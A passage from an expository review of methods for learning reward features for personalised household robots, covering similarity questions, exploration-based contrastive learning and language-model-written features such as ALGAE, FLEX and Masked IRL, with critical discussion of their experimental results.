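Someone who can't name a feature may still recognise it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. Two paths may look different, but if both keep the cup low and far from the laptop, a person who cares about height and distance from the laptop may call them similar. The answer doesn't depend on whether the person wants the cup near the laptop or far from it, so the same features should serve for both preferences.

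The robot trains a network so that distances between features match these judgements. Let d(A, B) be the squared distance between the features of trajectories A and B. If the person says that A and P are alike and N is the odd one out, the training reduces the triplet loss

max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 )

where α is a margin. Suppose α = 1, and the network currently puts A at a squared distance of 4 from P and 1 from N. The loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, so training pulls A and P together and pushes N away. Once the squared distances are 0.5 and 2, the formula gives max(−0.5, 0) = 0, and this answer causes no further change. Since A and P are interchangeable, the robot adds a second copy of the loss with their roles reversed.

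Bobu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with trajectories of 2,037 numbers each. Simulated users cared about the same four features as in the coffee scene. With 100 similarity answers, the learned features were no more useful than random ones for predicting preferences. With 500 or 1,000 answers, the learned features beat every alternative, including a variational autoencoder, which did very badly on the arm. A network with random, untrained parameters often did better than one trained on other users' preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences can teach a network accidental patterns that make the next reward harder to learn than it would be for an untrained network.

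Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about height above the table and distance from the laptop. The features learned from all 1,000 answers were twice as good as those from a random network at recovering the two true features. They also predicted each participant's preferences better (p = 0.025), even when the training left out that participant's own similarity answers (p = 0.043). A robot could therefore adapt to a new user more quickly by relying on earlier users' answers and letting the new user skip the similarity task. However, the gain was much smaller than in simulation, and this study compared the learned features only with the random network's.

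The method also needed many answers to learn two features that an engineer could write down in a minute. Similarity judgements may not be as free of preferences as Bobu and colleagues hoped. Some participants struggled when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which feature should have more weight.

### Using what people explore

Feature traces and similarity questions require extra work from people before the robot becomes more useful to them. Dennler and colleagues wanted to learn features from something people do anyway. Their method, contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA), uses the choices people make while browsing a library of robot behaviours and trying out the ones that look interesting.

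The data came from the 25 people mentioned earlier, who customised four signals for a Kuri, a small wheeled household robot that helped people find objects in a room. The signals meant that the robot was idle, was searching, was carrying the object, or had found it but needed help to fetch it. Each signal combined one of 5,192 videos, shown on the robot's screen, with one of 867 sounds and one of 2,125 head movements. Dennler and colleagues chose signals because tastes in them vary widely, whereas people tend to settle on a few effective behaviours in purely functional tasks. Unlike Bobu and colleagues in their study of similarity questions, they also didn't have to tell participants what to prefer.

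Participants could filter and scroll through up to 100 options at a time and play any of them on the robot. They tried out about 73 behaviours each, at an average of 9 seconds per behaviour. The method turns this browsing into training data in three steps:

1. Split each set of options on the screen into the behaviours that the person tried, called explored, and the rest, called ignored.
2. Form triplets by drawing two behaviours from one group and one from the other. Half of the triplets have two explored behaviours and half have two ignored ones.
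3. Train a network with the same triplet loss as for similarity questions, treating the two from the same group as alike.

Suppose a person sees 100 sounds and plays five of them. The five explored sounds form 10 pairs, and combining each pair with each of the 95 ignored sounds gives 950 triplets. The ignored sounds form 4,465 pairs, and combining each of those with each of the five explored sounds gives another 22,325. The person produces all this data in less than a minute while looking for a good sound.

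The data are noisy, however. Someone looking for a cheerful chime may ignore a siren because it is alarming and a cough because it is disgusting, yet the training pulls the siren and the cough together. People may also ignore a behaviour because they never noticed it, or play one to find out what the robot can do. The method relies on this noise averaging out over many searches, so that behaviours that tend to attract the same people end up close together. Dennler and colleagues also tried giving more weight to later choices, because people might have a clearer idea of what they wanted by then, but this made no consistent difference.

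### How well the explored features worked

The test used the rankings mentioned earlier, in which 42 people each ranked ten sets of five behaviours. Each ranking implies ten pairwise comparisons, so each person provided 100. The fifth and tenth sets included winners from earlier sets, and the researchers took the top behaviour in the last set as the person's favourite.

They compared seven ways of obtaining features: a random network, large networks already trained on videos and sounds, an autoencoder (AE), a variational autoencoder (VAE), CLEA alone, and CLEA combined with each type of autoencoder. They tested video, sound and head movement with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 features each, making 15 comparisons. In each comparison, they fitted a weighted sum of the features to the rankings and averaged the alignment score over the 100 pairs. A version of CLEA, either alone or combined with an autoencoder,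 scored highest in 13 of the 15. The table gives the scores for 8 and 128 features.

| Features | Video, 8 | Video, 128 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 128 | Head, 8 | Head, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.005 | 0.004 | about 0 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.272 |
| Pretrained | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| AE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.154 |
| VAE | 0.269 | 0.033 | 0.234 | 0.077 | 0.207 | 0.346 |
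| CLEA | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.046 | **0.284** | 0.217 |
| CLEA + AE | **0.315** | **0.275** | 0.260 | 0.140 | 0.079 | 0.147 |
| CLEA + VAE | 0.196 | 0.147 | **0.438** | **0.175** | 0.009 | **0.377** |

Winning 13 out of 15 cases is less decisive than it seems, because the winner could be any of three versions, and a designer has to pick one in advance. Comparing the variational autoencoder with and without CLEA is fairer. Adding CLEA improved the score in 11 of the 15 cases and raised the average from 0.20 to 0.26. The benefit was real but moderate, and most of it came from the sounds. For head movements, the two averages were practically equal.

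CLEA alone averaged 0.16, lower than the variational autoencoder, which used no data from people. Exploration therefore seems to work best as a supplement to reconstruction. Dennler and colleagues observe that reconstruction often helped with videos and sounds but could hurt with head movements, which they attribute to the similar joint positions of fear and excitement. This explanation fits the results for short feature lists, where adding either autoencoder made CLEA much worse on head movements. With 128 features, however, adding the variational autoencoder raised the score from 0.217 to 0.377, perhaps because a long list can represent both the shape of a movement and its meaning.

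All the scores are low. The highest is 0.438, while a robot that served Ana with Ben's weights would score 0.63. The averages include the first few comparisons, when every method had little data, but they don't suggest that a robot using these features would soon learn its user's preferences. The scores are also somewhat unstable. In an appendix that compares variants of the training, the method and list length that scored 0.438 score 0.524, and CLEA with an autoencoder has an eight-feature video score of 0.440 instead of 0.315. That second change is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

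The study's choice of target is a further problem. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so Dennler and colleagues used the features of the person's favourite behaviour instead. Suppose someone cares only about how cheerful a sound is, so their true weights on cheerfulness and loudness are (1, 0). If their favourite sound happens to be both cheerful and loud, its features are (1, 1). A robot that has learned the true weights would then score 0.71, while one that has wrongly learned that loudness matters just as much would score a perfect 1. Each set of features also produces its own target, so scores of 0.438 with one set and 0.234 with another aren't measured against the same thing. A method may do well partly because its features suit this way of scoring.

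Feature sets are easier to compare by how well they predict people's choices, since whether a prediction is correct doesn't depend on the features. Dennler and colleagues trained a small neural network on 70% of each person's data and tested it on the rest. They also trained networks on the raw behaviours, without learning features first.

| Behaviour | Raw data | CLEA + AE |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 93.8% | 97.3% |
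| Sound | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Head movement | 56.9% | 97.1% |

For head movements, the raw data gave predictions barely better than a coin toss, but a random network did about as well as the best versions of CLEA, and the differences between the seven methods were not significant. A random network contains no information about what people like, so this result is not evidence for learning features from other people first. The improvement came from replacing the raw joint angles, which the larger network overfitted, with a fixed, short list of numbers. For videos and sounds, CLEA with an autoencoder beat the features learned without people, so the exploration data clearly contributed there.

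Accuracies this high could also partly reflect memorisation. Winners came back in later sets, so some behaviours could appear in both the training and the test data. A network could then predict a choice by memorising which videos the person liked, without learning features that apply to videos the person has never seen.

The study supports one important part of the case for CLEA. Features learned from 25 people's browsing carried over to the preferences of the 42 different people who did the ranking, so a new user could benefit without browsing first. But the researchers analysed the rankings only after collecting them all, and no robot changed its behaviour while a participant was teaching it. In Dennler and colleagues' later experiment with 14 people, robots did adapt live using learned features, but the experiment compared ways of choosing questions, not ways of learning features. No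 one has yet tested whether CLEA would get a person to a robot they like in fewer minutes.

It would also be harder to apply to Ana's coffee. People can judge a picture or a sound at a glance, but they would need a quick summary of 100 ways to carry a cup before they could decide which to try. Dennler and colleagues point out that people may also stop exploring once they know a robot well, because they have already found the behaviours they like. And because the features have no names, a robot can't tell Ana that it is unsure how much she cares about her laptop, although it can explain a feature by showing the most similar signal that somebody designed earlier.

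## Features written and edited with language models

CLEA's features have no names, but Ana could describe the one she cares about in a sentence, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop." That sentence tells a robot which feature matters, which her demonstrations of carrying the cup leave unclear, but it doesn't specify how long a detour is worth taking. Several recent methods therefore use both. A language model turns the sentence, or the difference between two trajectories, into a short program that computes a feature, and demonstrations set the feature's weight.

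A robot can ask far fewer questions if the person names the features that matter. In the earlier estimate, the robot needed 23 bits to find which four of 128 features mattered to Ana, and getting them would take at least 23 comparisons. Ana could name the four features in four short sentences, if the robot understood them.

Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, give the language model an example program to imitate. At each moment, it measures the horizontal distance d from the robot's hand to an object, and it counts only the part that falls short of 40 centimetres:

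φ(τ) = sum over moments of max(0, 0.4 − d)

Path A, which stayed at least half a metre from the laptop, would score 0. Path B passed at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, so it would score 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. A negative weight makes the robot prefer path A. But Ana never chose the 40-centimetre limit. Every path outside that zone scores 0, so no weight could make the robot keep 60 centimetres away.

### Adding a feature that explains a difference

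Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, find missing features without asking the person to name them. Their method, ALGAE, starts with one feature, distance from the goal, and repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights to the person's demonstrations with the maximum-entropy method, and find the best trajectory under those weights.
2. Compare that trajectory with a demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
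3. Otherwise, show a language model both trajectories, the task and the positions of the objects, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Ask the model to write code for the feature, add it to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose Ana's demonstration curves round the laptop and the robot's trajectory goes straight over it. Ana might like curved paths, but a language model trained on text about coffee damaging computers can propose distance from the laptop as a feature.

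Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing at a time. The table gives the reward of the robot's trajectory after the relevant object had moved, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible trajectory) to 1 (the best).

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
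| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Uprightness of cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop and none for the person. In three simple grid worlds it scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while the two versions without its step-by-step comparison scored between 0.72 and 0.90. Those versions tended to produce many irrelevant features, so much of ALGAE's advantage probably came from keeping the list short. When the model listed all the features at once, it made little difference whether the weights came from demonstrations or from the model itself, perhaps because the simulated users wanted what most people want.

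The stopping rule in step 2 made the test easier because it compared trajectories using the true features, which a robot in Ana's home wouldn't have. Ana would have to tell the robot when its behaviour was good enough, or it might keep adding features she didn't need.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the entire reward function as code, using an evolutionary search to fit it to expert trajectories. People can inspect this code, as they can ALGAE's features. Keeping the weights separate from the features also helps in a shared home, because Ben can reuse Ana's features and change only a few weights.

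### Ignoring what the sentence leaves out

A sentence about the laptop also suggests what the robot can ignore. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe each moment of the coffee task with 19 numbers for the position and rotation of the hand and the positions of the laptop, table and person. A neural network computes the reward from these numbers and the instruction. Given "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant. During training, the program changes each of the other numbers at random and penalises the network if its reward changes:

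penalty = sum over irrelevant numbers j of |R(s with j changed) − R(s)|

For example, if moving the person changes the reward by 0.3, the penalty pushes that effect towards zero. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant would be simpler, but a wrong mark would then remove information the network needs. In simulation, deletion worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model.

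Instructions can be ambiguous too. If Ana only says "stay away", the language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and guesses what she meant. For six simple preferences, its guesses included the right one 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions raised the share of marked numbers that mattered from 53% to 71%. With instructions that were clear from the start, the share was 79%.

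A network that received the instruction only as an extra input needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match this method's accuracy. The method's regret was 44.8% lower than that network's on demonstrations that two experts gave with a real arm. This is good evidence that knowing what matters speeds up learning, since both networks learned from the same demonstrations and instructions. However, both had first trained on 40 simulated preferences, so they were not learning from a new user's demonstrations alone.

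### From one laptop to all electronics

Ana's sentence mentions only her laptop, but she may want coffee kept away from her phone too. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles new objects without changing the learned reward. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary trajectories, such as the shortest path, and describes the intent behind the demonstrations. In the coffee task, this might be to keep liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When a phone appears, the model identifies it as playing the same role as the laptop, so the robot computes the reward as if the phone were a laptop. The model treats new objects that don't fit the intent as irrelevant.

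A person's intent determines which objects belong together. Someone who packs a paintbrush for an art class would probably also want modelling clay but not a toothbrush, even though a toothbrush looks more like a paintbrush and has a more similar name. If the person is only setting aside painting supplies, the clay doesn't belong either.

Amin and colleagues tested the method in simulation with more than 50 objects, using different ones for training and testing. It was better than the next-best method at predicting which of two trajectories a simulated user preferred, by 7% for carrying a mug and for sweeping paper items away from a spill, and by 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer. They warn that language models can vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer. For example, if the only valuable object in Ana's demonstrations is a laptop, she might be protecting laptops,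 electronics or anything expensive. They also warn that the robot doesn't yet hold back when it is unsure.

### Adding, generalising and masking

A robot that learns from one person over many months may need to add features, widen them and remove them. Lee and colleagues combine these repairs in a method called FLEX. Each time the person types a correction, a language model receives it along with the task, the earlier corrections, a description of the scene and the current features. It can then edit the list in three ways:

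- Add: the model proposes one new feature and writes code for it, or replies that the list already covers the correction.
- Generalise: the model states the intent behind the correction in at most two sentences. If an existing feature is too specific for that intent, the model widens it using a property in the scene description, such as "electronic".
- Mask: the model considers each feature separately and removes it if the robot doesn't need it to compute the reward.

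Demonstrations then set the weights of the features that remain. Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with five corrections to a robot carrying coffee.

| What is on the table | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl, which the person wrongly thinks matters | "Go near the bowl" | Add distance from the bowl |
| The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add distance from the laptop |
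| The bowl and the laptop, overlapping | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl feature |
| The laptop and a phone, overlapping | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise from the laptop to electronics |

In the fourth scene, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop, so the mistake remains hidden until somebody removes the laptop.

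Generalising can also change how much each object counts, because the example programs average over all the objects that share a property. If path B's score of 0.6 came from passing the only device on the table, adding a second device far from the path would halve the score to 0.3. The robot would then be more willing to take that path, even though the first device would be in just as much danger.

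### Seven ways to start with the wrong features

Lee and colleagues tested whether a robot needs all three edits by building seven scenarios on a nine-by-nine grid, covering every combination of the edits. In the kitchen version, the person says "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A robot whose initial features are its distances from the goal and the fridge may have to add distance from the stove, generalise it to all heat sources and mask distance from the fridge.

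The table gives the normalised reward for FLEX and three other methods. The first, ALGAE, can only add features. The second lists every feature that might be relevant and then masks some of them. The third asks the language model to rewrite the list of features freely.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | List and mask | Free rewriting | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
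| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Lee and colleagues designed the scenarios around FLEX's own edits, so methods without some of those edits unsurprisingly did worse. The comparison with free rewriting is more informative because that method could make any edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, so the language model seems to benefit from considering each kind of edit separately.

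In separate trials, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one error. FLEX still scored close to 1 in most scenarios, so some errors must do little harm. For example, learning from the demonstrations can give a surplus feature a weight near zero.

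### What happens as corrections accumulate

Lee and colleagues then ran five-stage sequences on a simulated Franka arm. Besides the coffee task, the arm had to carry a lit candle past tissues and paper towels, and a bowling ball past a wineglass and a plate. After each correction, they tested the new feature list on all five stages to see whether it still worked on earlier stages and whether it would work on later ones.

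FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring highly. The other methods needed more corrections, and their performance got worse as corrections accumulated. They added irrelevant features, failed to broaden earlier ones and fitted the latest scene too closely.

Twelve people then corrected the robot in their own words. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the list-and-mask method, with a different task for each method. They watched the robot's current trajectory and a goal trajectory in simulation, and typed what should change.

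- Participants rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047).
- They rated it significantly above the list-and-mask method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031).
- Differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant.

The researchers also combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had given on a real arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence, so ordinary people's wording was good enough to produce useful features. But the study didn't test whether one person could supply both the corrections and the demonstrations. It also didn't test whether FLEX could learn what participants themselves wanted, because the researchers had assigned the preferences and shown everyone the goal.

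### Typical features and unusual people

FLEX did well on all five stages after only one or two corrections, before anyone had mentioned the phone. The language model had presumably widened "laptop" to "electronics" without being told to, which matched the assigned preference. But if Ana wanted to protect only her laptop, because it holds her thesis, she would say the same sentence, and the robot would take pointless detours around her old phone.

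Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX relies on the model's common sense, which handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when the desired behaviour matches what the model would predict. These limits seriously weaken such results as evidence of personalisation, because almost everyone wants coffee kept away from electronics and candles away from tissues, so a manufacturer could build those preferences in. A robot mainly needs to learn from Ana how her preferences differ from other people's.

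The objection is weaker when a person puts unusual weights on ordinary features. If Ben likes the cup close to his laptop, the robot still needs only the distance between them as a feature, and his demonstrations can show that he wants that distance to be small. In Hwang and colleagues' simulations, users could want more of a feature, want less of it or not care about it. With five features, this gave 242 possible preferences, including some for staying close to the laptop.

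Unusual features are harder, but a person can sometimes name them. If Ana says "be careful with my grandmother's bowl", the model can add distance from the bowl as a feature. It would struggle to extend that feature to everything her grandmother gave her, because FLEX generalises only with properties in the scene description, which in Lee and colleagues' example describes the bowl as wooden, lightweight, round and dishware. Someone who hates motor noise would have a different problem, because the model is instructed to produce features based on the robot's position relative to visible objects. Designers could relax these restrictions, but they would still need people to mention features that no model could guess.

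### When the robot should ask

One reply to the objection is that a robot can ask when it isn't sure. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, show a language model two scenes in which a person behaved differently, though the instruction doesn't explain why. For example, someone throwing away a can might walk straight over a shirt but go round a drill. The model lists possible reasons and gives each a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities is below 1, the robot accepts the most likely reason, and otherwise it asks the person.

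Twelve people described their favourite foods, preferred serving dishes and objects to avoid. Robots that used these answers succeeded more often than robots that relied on the language model's guesses. The participants found describing a preference easier and less frustrating than editing a list of features. The scenarios came with background stories, but the participants decided what they preferred. The robots learned to imitate actions rather than infer rewards.

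Asking helps only if the model's probabilities reflect the chance that it is wrong. The phrase "favourite food" makes it obvious that the answer depends on the person, but "don't spill on my laptop" does not. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), so the robot would ask. If the model gives electronics a probability of 90% and the laptop alone 10%, the entropy is only 0.33, and the robot would act on the typical explanation, which is wrong for Ana. Newer models may write better code and estimate their uncertainty better, but they still couldn't learn about Ana's thesis from her sentence, which doesn't mention it.

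Ana could also correct the robot afterwards by saying "the phone doesn't matter". FLEX can't narrow a feature in a single edit, but it could add a feature for distance from the laptop and mask the one for distance from electronics. None of the seven scenarios or five-stage sequences tests narrowing, although a robot that widens features on its own will sometimes need to do it.

People also use words to say how much a feature matters. When someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the part about how much further. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses such remarks to update the weights. One language model picks out the features a remark concerns, and another estimates how far their weights should move and how confident the robot should be. The robot combines these estimates with the person's push and holds the other weights almost fixed. In the earlier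 example, Ana's accidental upward movement raised the weight on height by 0.4. If the robot let unmentioned weights move only a hundredth as far, the rise would be 0.004. This method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using pushes alone or simpler ways of combining them with words. However, it assumes that the robot already has the right features.

A model may also fail to follow an unusual preference even when the person states it. *RobotValues* (2026) tested models that plan a household robot's actions from images and text. The models often failed to prioritise a requested value when it conflicted with their default preferences. FLEX is less prone to this because it sets feature weights from demonstrations. But if the language model masks a feature because it seems irrelevant, no demonstration can give that feature a weight.

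Demonstrations are also useful for robots that don't infer a reward. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions directly into robot actions. The models followed preferences poorly without extra training, but learned them better after training on demonstrations. They still had difficulty applying those preferences to new layouts and tasks.
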